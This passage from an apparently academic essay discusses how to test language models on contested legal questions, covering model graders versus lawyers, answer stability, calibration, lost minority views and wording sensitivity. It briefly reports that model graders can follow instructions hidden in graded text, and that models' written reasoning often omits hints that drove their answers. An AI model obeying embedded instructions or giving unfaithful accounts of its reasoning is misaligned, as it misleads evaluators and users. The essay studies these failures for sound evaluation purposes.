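The team then left out each lawyer in turn and checked whether that lawyer's mark or the model graders' was closer to the average of the other two lawyers' marks. The model graders' was closer on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers. This is good evidence that they can replace a single lawyer when the aim is to estimate an average mark. It is weaker evidence for contested questions, because a grader can come close to an average by giving middling marks that no lawyer would give. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), for instance,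 three Thai examiners gave one answer 1, 7 and 8 points, while three model graders gave it between 5.5 and 6. Fan and colleagues also found that model and human marks differed most where the humans disagreed most.

Taking the lowest score also causes a problem on contested questions. If one of the three model graders rejects a minority reading that some governments hold, the answer gets a low score regardless of how the other two grade it. Taking the median, or middle score, prevents a single grader from forcing a low result.

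In *GPBAM*, Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) use the median of three graders' scores. Their benchmark has 81 public-law cases from a German course that prepares students for the state exam. A model must write a complete legal opinion for each case, and the reference solutions average 7,080 words. The 32 models tested range from 2024 releases to Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, both from 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 76.42 out of 100, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model scored lowest, at 4.81.

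The researchers also had the graders mark three control answers for each case. The reference solution scored 100, while a solution to a different case and a copy of the facts each scored 0. A grader that failed these tests would be useless, but they are easy to pass because the graders could see the reference solution.

In another experiment, seven of the models received the text of the provisions cited in the reference solution, and their scores rose by only 2 to 6 points. Most of these models were far from the strongest in the study, but the result is a reason to give separate marks for stating a rule and for applying it.

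The three graders ranked the 32 models almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.99. For individual essays, the correlations were lower, at 0.78 to 0.81. Averaging over 81 cases removes much of this disagreement, but the grid test has only eleven versions of one case, so averaging isn't a reliable fix there. The graders also differed in severity, giving Claude Opus 5 average scores of about 70, 74 and 90.

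No lawyer has graded these essays, so the agreement could partly reflect shared mistakes. Human marks would not settle every dispute. Zubaer and colleagues cite a German study in which many markers regraded the same exam answers. On a scale from 0 to 18, the harshest and most generous marks for an answer were 6.47 points apart on average. Two randomly chosen markers would usually be closer than that, because the gap between the highest and lowest marks grows with the number of markers.

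*BenGER* (2026), another German benchmark, used a model to grade ten aspects of each solution, including whether it identifies the issues, cites the right law and applies the law to the facts. According to Zubaer and colleagues, the model's marks had a correlation of 0.76 and a kappa of 0.60 with those of human markers. A rubric for the grid case has to omit one of the ten aspects, whether the result is correct. A grader given a single reference solution would also tend to favour that solution's conclusion, so the tester should supply two good solutions that reach opposite results and check that the grader gives both full marks.

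The human-rights pilot by Thais and colleagues does not use language models as graders. It tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 and the much smaller Qwen 3.5-9B in May 2026, asking each question five times. Overall accuracy ranged from 33.9% for Qwen to 57.7% for Gemini. One task was to rank legal rules by authority and relevance, with binding treaties above non-binding guidance. The best model's ranking was close enough to the expected order on only 24% of these items.

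For the open question about remedies, software converted each answer and the reference answer into lists of numbers that represent their content, then measured how similar the lists were. An answer counted as correct if the similarity was at least 0.71, the cut-off that best matched two people's ratings of 40 answers. But the two raters agreed on which answers were good enough barely more than chance would predict (kappa 0.02). The software's kappa with their combined ratings was 0.54 on the answers used to choose the cut-off and 0.12 on answers held back for testing.

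By this measure, Qwen got 53% of the remedies right, about the same as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, although it was far behind both at recalling the applicable rule. The researchers suggest that open-ended remedies may be easier for small models. It seems at least as likely that the measure is too crude to separate good answers from mediocre ones. The measure would be especially unsuitable for the grid case, because "this was an armed attack" and "this was not an armed attack" share nearly all their words.

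### Where model graders go wrong

The clearest failure comes from a Polish exam for candidates to decide public-procurement disputes. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models write rulings on an exam case and submitted them to the official examiners. They then gave GPT-4o the same rulings, the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

| Model | Examiners' total (of 100) | GPT-4o's total (of 100) | Examiners on legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o on legal provisions (of 30) |
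|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

GPT-4o would have comfortably passed all three rulings, though the examiners would have failed them. It also rated the ruling from Bielik, a small Polish model, almost the same as the other two. On language and style, however, its marks for the GPT-4.1 and Claude rulings were within a point of the examiners'. The examiners said some of the rulings looked professional until they read them closely.

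The zero scores for legal provisions partly reflect a strict standard. The examiners complained that GPT-4.1 and Bielik mostly repeated provisions already named in the exam case, while Claude cited some that don't exist. The same standard makes sense for the grid case, because the question already mentions Article 51 and an answer shouldn't earn credit just for repeating it.

The study covers only three rulings on one case, so it can't show how often model graders fail. The three models and the grader date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models have surpassed them all. GPT-4o was also the most generous of the four graders whose severity Fan and colleagues compared. But newer graders may share part of this weakness. When Zubaer and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 regrade 21 of their essays, it ranked them much as the three regular graders had, but its scores rose by only about 5.6 points for every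 10-point rise in theirs. Its comments suggested that the regular graders, all mid-sized open models, were too lenient about invented provisions and reversed results.

Both studies suggest that model graders are least reliable on cited authorities, which are the easiest to check by other means. A person or a program can look up whether a cited case exists, and a lawyer can then read the passage. Model graders can do a first pass on coverage and facts. Lawyers should mark the judgment items, at least until the tester has shown that a model grader treats good arguments on both sides equally.

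According to *SoK*, model graders can also change their marks between runs, give higher marks to long answers, and follow instructions hidden in the text they are grading. In the German benchmark, models that wrote longer opinions tended to score higher (correlation 0.71), and the researchers could not tell whether the longer opinions were more complete or the graders gave higher marks for length itself. A tester can check whether a grader rewards length by padding a good answer with repetition and having the grader mark both versions.

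Planted errors are just as useful. The tester can take a sound answer and insert a fictitious judgment, misstate the Court's test or reverse only the final sentence, then count how many errors the grader catches. This tests the grader directly on the grid case without requiring agreement on the threshold.

### Whether stated reasons show how a model decided

A model could answer "yes" because the prompt contains the words "malicious code", then write a respectable argument about scale and effects. That argument would earn full marks under the rubric. The rubric measures only what researchers call plausibility (whether an explanation convinces a reader), not faithfulness (whether it reflects what actually produced the answer).

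There is some reason to expect a model's stated reasons to be faithful when they come before the conclusion, because each new token depends on the text before it. An argument can therefore influence the conclusion only if it is written first. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. This often changed the final answer on some kinds of question but rarely on others. The tester should therefore ask for the conclusion last, though this doesn't guarantee that the reasoning is faithful.

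But other evidence suggests that a model's written reasoning can leave out what determined its answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet's ruling in the Polish exam may be another example of this. The examiners found the outcome largely correct but the reasoning inconsistent, so the model may have reached the outcome some other way. It may also have guessed, since there were few possible outcomes.

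In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained LEGAL-BERT, a small classifier from 2020 that writes no explanations, to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They then used two techniques, MaRC and ISR, to pick out the fragments of each case that most affected the prediction. On a measure of how far the classifier's confidence falls when the fragments are removed, MaRC scored 0.78 and ISR 0.62, compared with 0.45 for random fragments.

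A legal expert then read the fragments from ten cases. In nine cases under ISR and seven under MaRC, the expert found that the fragments neither supported a violation nor gave enough information to establish one. Many were scraps such as parts of dates or clauses without a verb. The fragments had influenced the classifier, but a lawyer would not recognise them as reasons. The techniques themselves cut sentences apart, so the expert's verdict partly reflects the techniques. The study used one expert, ten cases and a model very different from a modern chatbot, so it mainly shows that an explanation can be faithful to a model without being plausible to a lawyer.

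The team also asked three open models, released in 2023 and 2024, to grade the fragments. The best agreement with the expert was a kappa of 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71.

A formal check of the kind Heydari and Leowald propose would help with part of the problem, because it records which rule the program applied at each step from the premises to the conclusion. But the model still supplies the premises, and its stated reason for calling the outage "grave" could be as unfaithful as any other explanation.

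A practical way to test a chatbot's stated reason is to change the fact it cites as decisive. Suppose a model classifies an incident as an armed attack in 18 of 20 runs and usually cites the two deaths as decisive. The tester removes the deaths and runs the case again. If the model now answers "yes" in 5 of 20 runs, the stated reason was probably genuine. If it still answers "yes" in 18 and cites the length of the outage instead, the deaths probably made little difference, although the model might treat either fact as sufficient.

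A legal adviser who checks every step of a model's argument can use a good argument even if the model didn't use it to reach its answer. But someone who wants to predict how the model will classify the next incident needs the stated reasons to be the ones that drive its answers.

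## Repeated runs, stated doubt and lost minority views

Predicting a model's next classification also requires knowing whether the model would repeat its last one. The simplest test is to ask the same question many times, each in a fresh conversation, and count the answers. Stability is the share of runs that return the most common answer, so a model that finds an armed attack in 14 of 20 runs has a stability of 70%. Stability can't fall below 50% on a yes-or-no question.

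### The same question twenty times

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) ran this test on 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. They left out very short cases, which tend to be decided on procedural grounds, very long ones, which are hard to summarise, and cases based on state law, which differs between states. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. It also changed the names of people and companies, since the original opinions were almost certainly in the models' training data. They told it to make both sides equally strong and not to hint at who had won.

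Three models then answered each question 20 times, reasoning step by step before they named a winner. The researchers set the temperature to 0 and chose the other settings to minimize randomness. They counted a model as unstable on a question if any of its 20 answers differed from the rest.

| Model | Unstable questions (of 500) | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 (10.6%) | 52.9% |
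| GPT-4o | 215 (43.0%) | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 252 (50.4%) | 46.4% |

A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found none of the analysis unsound. The models had weighed the arguments differently between runs. In one case about commercial speech, the outcome depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, a standard about as open to interpretation as "scale and effects". Each of the three models reached both conclusions across its runs.

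Low agreement with the courts is unsurprising, because a third of the judges in each case would have decided it the other way. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme report a margin of error of about one percentage point for these figures. That margin treats all 10,000 answers from a model as independent, but the 20 answers to each question are mostly repeats. Based on the 500 questions instead, the margin is closer to four points, so none of the three models did clearly better or worse than a coin toss. The models agreed with each other much more often, on 70% to 79% of answers. This may be because the summaries tilted some questions towards one side, or because similar training led the models to similar answers.

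All three models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on models from 2026. Newer models were much steadier in a different experiment, reported in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), which gave models an exercise that 61 US federal judges had already done. After an invented car accident, a court must decide whether to apply the law of Kansas, which limits damages for pain and suffering to $250,000, or the law of Nebraska, which has no limit. In some versions the case is in Wyoming, where courts must apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In others it is in South Dakota, where courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the designers took to be the state where both people lived.

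The judges reached the intended result 52% of the time. GPT-5 reached it in all 200 runs (25 for each of eight versions), even though OpenAI fixes that model's temperature at 1. Gemini 3 Pro also reached it every time. Six other models reached it between 50% and 92% of the time.

Small variations are less likely to show in a choice between two options than in an exam mark, and free text varies even more. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, three recent models marked the same 15 Thai bar-exam answers three times at temperature 0. Claude Opus 4.6 gave nearly identical marks each time, while the marks of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro had average standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.39 points on a ten-point scale. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model listed the legal issues in 50 judgments twice, with identical settings. The overlap between the two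 lists, measured by F1, was 78%, within the 73% to 84% range for the model's overlap with human experts. A model could therefore answer "yes" on the grid case every time and still list different issues before reaching that answer.

### How many runs are enough

If a model gives its less common answer with probability *q* on each run, the chance that *n* runs include that answer at least once is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

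If a model gives an answer 5% of the time, a tester who runs it 20 times has a 64% chance of seeing that answer at least once. Raising the chance to 95% takes 59 runs.

| How often the less common answer appears | 5 runs | 20 runs | 60 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 45% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 95% | 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 25% | 76% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

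More runs would therefore have found more unstable questions in the appeals test, with the largest increases probably for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. Both had unusually many questions on which only one or two of the 20 answers differed, so they probably had others on which a rare answer did not appear in 20 runs. A percentage of unstable questions means little unless the tester also reports the number of runs.

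The chance that two users get opposite answers is easier to compare between studies than whether a question counts as "unstable". If *s* is the model's stability on a yes-or-no question, that chance is 2*s*(1 − *s*). Questions with stabilities of 95% and 70% would both count as "unstable", but the chance of opposite answers is about 10% for the first and 42% for the second.

If a model gives the same answer in all 20 runs, the true share of the other answer could still be as high as 16%, according to the formula used earlier for clear cases. With 100 identical answers, the upper limit is just under 4%. The grid case has eleven versions and five prompts (one on force, three on armed attack and one on State C), so running each combination 20 times produces 1,100 answers, and running each 100 times produces 5,500. The tester should use the settings that users will have and spread the runs over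 several days, because the load on a provider's servers may affect the results.

Running one model more times doesn't show what another model would answer. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of models as graders, found that grading models can each be consistent and still disagree with one another. It suggests that the choice of grader may harm a benchmark more than one grader's random variation does.

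### Why instability is a poor sign of legal doubt

In the appeals test, Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times on 447 of the 500 questions, even though every question had divided a court. The test therefore gives little support for treating identical answers as a sign that the law is settled, or changing answers as a sign that it is unclear.

The models also changed their answers on different questions. The correlation between two models' stability scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.18, so one model's stability accounted for at most about 3% of the variation in another's. All three models were unstable on only 24 questions, compared with the 11 or 12 expected by chance. If legal difficulty were the main cause, the models should have been unstable on the same questions, but most of the instability was specific to each model.

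The test contained no easy questions, so it can't show whether models change their answers more often on contested cases than on clear ones. A mix of easy and hard questions might well have produced higher correlations. The grid test can check this because it includes clear cases, such as the opened dam and the defaced website.

Changing answers do show that a model is close to its own threshold between verdicts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a grading model called Jev, which attaches a probability to each verdict. Over five passes through a set of chemistry answers, about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once, all on items where its average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that 21.2% of a grader's outcomes changed on an identical rerun, but it had deliberately chosen two closely matched chatbots for the grader to compare.

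A model's tipping point may be far from the point where lawyers disagree. A model with a ten-minute threshold for an armed attack would give mixed answers about ten-minute power cuts, which almost every lawyer would say are not armed attacks. It would give the same answer every time about the 36-hour outage, on which lawyers may well disagree.

GPT-5's perfect record in the car-accident case leaves out the views of judges who decided differently. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard allows only one result, because the legal materials let courts depart from the law of the shared home state. One judge who did so noted that the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had all been in Kansas. In the South Dakota version with a Nebraska accident and a sympathetic plaintiff, only about 18% of judges chose Kansas law, while GPT-5 chose it in all 25 runs. The percentage is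 rough because each version had only about eight judges on average, and some judges may have decided as they did just because they disliked the limit on damages. Still, a lawyer who saw 25 identical answers would have had no reason to suspect that most judges had decided differently.

Identical answers can also be wrong. GPT-4.1 applied the law of the shared home state in every run, even in the Wyoming versions, where the rule required the law of the place of the accident, so it got half the versions wrong. Outside law, *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked models to select genes that met a statistical threshold. The lists were nearly identical from run to run, but some were wrong or empty every time.

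### Asking the model how contested a case is

Repeated answers are a poor guide to legal doubt, so the tester has to ask the model about it directly. It is clearer to ask "Of 100 international lawyers who read these facts, how many would say that State B suffered an armed attack?" than "How likely is it that this was an armed attack?" A reply of 60% to the second question might describe the model's own confidence, the share of lawyers who would agree, or the chance that a court would. The panel members answer the first question about their colleagues, so the tester can compare the model's estimate with both the real split and the experts' own guesses.

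Researchers usually test stated probabilities for calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. The grid case has no such outcome, but the tester can check whether the model's stated probability matches the share of a panel that answers "yes".

An early study, *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (Xu et al., 2024), collected judges' votes in about 11,000 cases at the European Court of Human Rights and compared them with the probabilities that classifiers gave for a violation. A 6–1 vote for a violation, for example, corresponds to a probability of 86%. The classifiers' probabilities matched the votes only to a limited extent, but did better on ordinary calibration, which considers only whether the classifiers predicted the majority's decision correctly.

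Court votes are an imperfect substitute for a panel. Only about 7% of the votes in this collection were split, so a model that always predicted unanimity would be right about 93% of the time. Judges also discuss a case before they vote, which can hide earlier disagreement. Xu and colleagues found that splits were associated mainly with a case's social and political context. The grid case removes much of that context by calling the countries A, B and C, so a panel may divide less over it than governments would over a real attack.

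*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of using a language model to predict how people's labels divide. It used posts and chatbot answers that several people had labelled, for example as hate speech or not. In one method, a model estimated the share of people who would choose a label. In the other, the model was asked ten times which label people were most likely to choose, and the researchers counted its answers. On the items that divided people most, the stated estimate came closer to the real split in 98% of matched comparisons. Counting was usually better at predicting the majority's label.

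They scored the estimates in two ways, which a tester could also use for the grid case. The first is the average gap between the estimated and real shares. The second is the correlation, across cases, between the variance implied by the model's estimates and the variance in people's answers, where a share *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). This variance is highest for an even split, so the correlation shows how well the estimates distinguish disputed cases from settled ones.

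Suppose the panel's "yes" shares are 2% for the defaced website, 60% for the base case and 98% for the dam, and a model estimates 30%, 50% and 70%. The correlation between actual and estimated disagreement is 1, because the model identifies the base case as the most disputed. But its estimates are off by 22 points on average and greatly exaggerate the doubt about the two clear cases. A model that estimates 2%, 40% and 98% also gets a correlation of 1, although it puts the majority on the wrong side of the base case, so the tester needs both scores.

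Training affects these estimates too. Many current models learn to reason by practising on problems with a single checkable answer, such as mathematics. Ni and colleagues compared these models with counterparts trained mainly on human feedback. On the most divisive items, the reasoning models came closer than their counterparts to the human split in only 18% of comparisons, and making them reason for longer did not reliably help. The counterparts usually did better when told to reason step by step, so reasoning itself is probably not the cause. Training that rewards one right answer may make a model give less weight to a second. The study tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on tasks outside law, so newer models would need to be tested on expert splits before concluding that they have the same weakness.

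Testers can also calculate a probability from the scores the model gives to the tokens "Yes" and "No". This can differ greatly from the number the model writes. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) reanalysed figures that the legal scholar Jonathan Choi had published on GPT-4.1. In one scenario, the token scores implied that the verdict changed in at least 28% of rewordings, while the model's stated confidence implied at most 3.5%. The written number matters more to users because they see only what the model writes.

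The tester can also let the model decline to choose. "The facts are insufficient" and "competent lawyers disagree" should be separate answers, because a single "cannot decide" could mean either of these, or only that the model tends to avoid definite answers. The test version of the grid case fixes all the facts, so a model that answered "the facts are insufficient" would usually have misread it. If the model answers "competent lawyers disagree", the clear cases again show whether it does so only out of habit.

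A panel of models can also abstain by failing to agree. Arbel and Hoffman hid a clause in each of 119 contracts and had several models predict it from the rest of the text. When they required a strict majority, the panel gave no answer for eight contracts. They warn that the models' errors were strongly correlated, so a panel provides less independent checking than its size suggests. In their main experiment, models recovered the hidden clause 88% of the time, compared with 59% for practising lawyers. The models were nearly always right when the clause was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed to something unusual. They still did better than the lawyers on unusual clauses, but the drop suggests that models lean towards the common answer.

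### When the minority view disappears

The Thai bar-exam study shows the same tendency on a question where two groups of lawyers read a rule differently. Three examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 answers using the official marking rules and reference solutions. On one question, about whether a company was bound by a deal with an outsider acting in good faith, three candidates reached the right conclusion but left out the decisive provision. The rules give 0 or 1 point to a right conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 to one with good reasoning, but they include no guidance on which description fits an answer that omits the decisive provision.

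| Candidate's answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro | GPT-5.4 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Second | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 | 1 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

Examiner A thought the omission was fatal, while B and C gave credit because the candidates had dealt with the substance of the missing provision. Both readings fit the rules. Yet 22 of the 26 models gave scores in or near the majority's range of 6 to 8, and three gave scores between the two readings. Only GPT-5.4 Nano scored close to A, and even it gave 5.5 to one of the three answers. The pattern held across developers, prices and model sizes.

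Of the 22 models in or near the majority's range, 16 had average marks inside it, four were a little below it and two above. Some may have got there for reasons that B and C would reject. GPT-5.4 Mini gave high marks for correct conclusions, even while noting that the reasoning was wrong or incomplete. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5, so its average of 4.8 only looks like a compromise between the readings.

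High agreement between models can therefore hide a dispute among human examiners. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement among any number of graders, is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the level expected by chance and negative for systematic disagreement. On this question it was −0.34 for the three examiners and 0.68 for the three main models. On the other two questions it was 0.75 for both groups.

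Choosing a model grader by its agreement with a human panel makes the problem worse. A grader that applied A's reading would match the panel's average poorly, so the tester would discard it. In the grid case, a tester who picked the models closest to the majority of a 12–8 panel would keep only models that output "yes", and the view of eight specialists would be missing from the results.

The Thai evidence is limited to three examiners' answers to one question, with one examiner dissenting. The Wilson interval for the true share of dissenters runs from 6% to 79%. If a third of examiners shared A's reading and the models were independent draws from the profession, about nine of the 26 models should have adopted it. The models clearly aren't independent draws, and nobody knows how many examiners would side with A.

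It is also unclear whether the models couldn't apply the strict reading or preferred the other one. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro all named the missing provision when they explained their marks, so they had noticed its absence, as A had. In the grid test, the tester can ask a model that always answers "yes" to write the best case for "no", then have experts who voted "no" mark it. A good answer would show that the model knows the minority view but doesn't volunteer it. Users who knew there was another side could then get it by asking for both.

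### Simulated panels

If models tend to converge, a tester might try to restore the missing views by telling a model to play different people. Dong and colleagues did this to make DELTA, their measure of how contested a policy is, cheaper to use. GPT-5 first listed people with a stake in the topic, in opposed pairs such as a university administrator and a student activist. In early trials, a model given only these labels gave a narrow range of answers, so the researchers added a step in which the model wrote a short paragraph about each person's values and concerns. Gemini 2.5 Flash then played each person at temperature 1 and judged whether a policy permitted a given case and whether the policy prohibited it.

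They typically used 30 simulated raters and 50 to 60 cases, because adding more barely changed the ranking of policies. This shows only that a smaller sample from the same pool gives a similar ranking. If GPT-5 never generates a certain kind of person, adding more of its simulated raters won't correct the omission.

For the comparison with real people, 30 American adults, split equally among Republicans, Independents and Democrats, judged each of 20 campus speech policies. The correlation of 0.48 mentioned earlier, which is moderate, is between the simulated and human rankings of these policies. With only 20 policies, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.05 to 0.75.

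Simpler methods did worse. When a model rated each policy's ambiguity from 1 to 7, its ratings were only weakly related to the human scores. Asking it to imagine situations and rate how much people would disagree also worked poorly. The researchers also designed a set of policies that either sounded clear but divided people or sounded unclear but did not. Both kinds of rating ranked these policies in almost the opposite order to DELTA.

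This seems to conflict with the finding by Ni and colleagues that asking for the expected split works better than counting answers. But the models in that study estimated the split on a particular post, while the models in the DELTA study rated a whole policy without a particular case. Models may be better at predicting disagreement about specific facts, which is a reason to give them the full text of the grid case instead of asking how contested the term "armed attack" is. The tasks differ in other ways too, so this explanation is tentative.

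A simulated panel for the grid case might include a legal adviser to a government that runs many cyber operations, one from a country whose grid has been attacked, and a scholar who follows the International Court closely. A model can base these characters on published positions and articles. For example, it can have a Cuban adviser repeat Cuba's objection to equating the malicious use of computers with an armed attack. It has much less evidence of how that adviser would weigh two deaths of disputed cause, and almost no evidence for the many countries that have published no position. Dong and colleagues warn that simulated raters may misrepresent people whose views are rare or distorted in the training data. These people are likely to include the lawyers a tester would find hardest to recruit.

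The comparison with real people also concerned the ranking of whole policies. Nobody has shown that if 12 of 20 simulated lawyers find an armed attack, about 60% of real ones would. The tester should therefore not use a simulated split as the reference distribution for scoring models. It is more useful as an inexpensive way to check the scenarios before the real panel meets. If the simulated advisers disagree because they read a sentence of the facts differently, the tester can rewrite that sentence. If they disagree about only one variant, such as the accident, that variant is a good candidate for the experts' limited time.

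## Changing the wording, the parties and the pressure

When a tester tells a model to play a Cuban legal adviser, its answer should change, but most other changes to a prompt should make no difference. Suppose that, on the same facts, a model answers "yes" when one user asks whether State B suffered an armed attack and "yes" when another asks whether State A's operation fell short of one. At least one answer is wrong, and anyone who knows about this weakness can get the answer they want by changing how they word the question.

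### Separating wording from chance

A change is legally irrelevant if no serious reading of the rule makes it matter. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, sort changes to criminal cases this way. Paraphrasing the facts, changing the defendant's gender or adding an irrelevant expert opinion should not change the verdict, but changing the intent or the severity of the harm may. Their robustness score is the share of pairs in which the answer stays the same. Their score for relevant changes counts any new answer as a success, even if it changes in the wrong direction, so the grid test also needs its written predictions.

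Some changes that look irrelevant, such as replacing "shut down" with "attacked" in the facts, would suggest a legal conclusion to the model. The grid case already contains the word "attack" once, in State B's warning about what State A was preparing, so a tester should check whether changing it to "operation" affects the answers.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Write two versions of each case that differ only in the irrelevant feature, and have lawyers confirm that the difference is irrelevant.
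2. Run the original in two separate batches and the changed version in a third, with the same number of fresh conversations in each.
3. Note the most common answer in each batch.
4. Count the cases in which that answer differs between the original and the changed version. Their share is the flip rate.
5. Count the cases in which it differs between the two batches of the original, and subtract their share from the flip rate.

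Suppose 18% of cases flip after rewording and 7% flip when the tester reruns the identical text. About 11 percentage points are then due to the wording. The subtraction is slightly too simple, because chance can also undo a flip that the wording caused. If wording changes a share *w* of the answers, and chance independently flips a share *r*, the observed flip rate *F* is

$$F = w(1-r) + (1-w)r, \quad\text{so}\quad w = \frac{F-r}{1-2r}$$

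This gives about 13% instead of 11%. But chance flips happen mostly in cases near the model's tipping point, so the corrected figure isn't necessarily more accurate. The number of cases matters more than the correction. With 100 cases, the 11-point estimate has a margin of error of roughly 9 points either way, and halving that takes 400 cases.

A flip rate also doesn't show the size or direction of the changes. A drop in a model's share of "yes" answers from 52% to 48% counts as a flip, but a drop from 95% to 55% doesn't, because most answers are still "yes". If flips in each direction are equally common, the rewording has made the answers less predictable without favouring either side. Testers should report the change in the "yes" share alongside the flip rate.

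### Nine ways to ask one question

Some of the best evidence on wording comes from a dispute about American judges' use of chatbots. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), a contractor wanted his insurance for "landscaping" to cover a claim over a trampoline he had installed in the ground. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, described in a separate opinion how he had asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, he asked about "physically restrained", a phrase in the federal sentencing guidelines, because a robber had threatened someone with a gun without touching them. American judges often read a text as an ordinary speaker would, and Newsom argued that models could help because they have learned from so much everyday writing. Miller's *Extraordinary Meaning* (2025) describes reactions ranging from enthusiasm to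 scepticism. According to United Policyholders' *AI and Insurance Policy Interpretation After Snell v. United Specialty*, Claude gave Newsom a slightly different definition when he entered the same prompt again.

In *Generative Interpretation* (2024), David Hoffman and Yonathan Arbel, who later ran the experiment with hidden contract clauses, argued that models can show what contract terms ordinarily mean, and that the method doesn't have to be perfect if it is harder to misuse than the alternatives. They had tested five scenarios with 20 paraphrases. Jonathan Choi then had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each scenario, and found that the answers varied considerably with the wording, whichever model he used and however he extracted its answer. But five scenarios is a small sample, and some of the machine-written paraphrases changed the meaning of the question.

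*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025; revised for a 2026 conference) used more scenarios and stricter rewordings. The team gave 15 models 138 short insurance disputes that 1,338 Americans had already judged, presenting each dispute in nine forms. Fourteen of the models were open-weight, from the tiny GPT-2 to 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, and the other was GPT-4. None was newer than 2024. The team chose mostly models with little training beyond pretraining on text and instruction tuning, because Newsom's argument rests on the amount of text that models are trained on.

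They compared the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its first word rather than sampling answers, so there was almost no random variation to subtract. The table, calculated from their counts, shows how often the answer to each form differed from the same model's majority answer across the nine forms.

| Form of the question | Against the model's own majority |
|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | 9% |
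| Is John covered, no or yes? | 13% |
| Is John not covered? | 24% |
| Choose A (not covered) or B (covered) | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | 24% |
| Choose A (covered) or B (not covered) | 39% |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | 44% |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | 50% |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | 61% |

All nine forms produced the same verdict in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of scenario and model, five of them with GPT-4. Unanimity is a harsh test because a single confusing question is enough to break it, and people also stumble over "Do you disagree that John is not covered?" A fairer measure is how often two forms picked at random give opposite verdicts. Calculated from the same counts, this rate is 31% for GPT-4 and 44% for the largest instruction-trained Llama. Even without the four worst forms, the verdicts were unanimous in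 only a third of the combinations.

A consistent model was not necessarily a good one. Purushothama and colleagues compare some models to stopped clocks because, on the plain yes-or-no question, three gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios and three more gave the same answer to at least 127.

They also checked whether a model's score for "covered" rose with the share of people who chose that answer, using *R*², the proportion of the variation in people's answers that a straight line through the model's scores accounts for. GPT-4 reached 0.60 and the largest instruction-trained Llama 0.52, both on the plain question, and no other model exceeded 0.27 on any form of the question. With a cut-off fitted to the human answers, GPT-4's scores matched the majority in 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". One of GPT-4's worst misses concerned an artist whose bathtub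 cracked while full of paint, under a policy that covered a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4's score strongly favoured "covered", but only 17% of people gave that answer.

About 30 people judged each scenario, so the human shares have a margin of error of up to 18 points, and even an ideal model would not have reached an *R*² of 1. Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, draws a more favourable conclusion from similar numbers. GPT-4 gave the same answer as most laypeople on 78% of questions from real American cases, and Martínez argues that models predict how people read a text about as well as judges do. Purushothama and colleagues reply that judges should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong about a fifth of the time. The two sides disagree mainly about whether to compare the model with perfection or with a judge and a dictionary.

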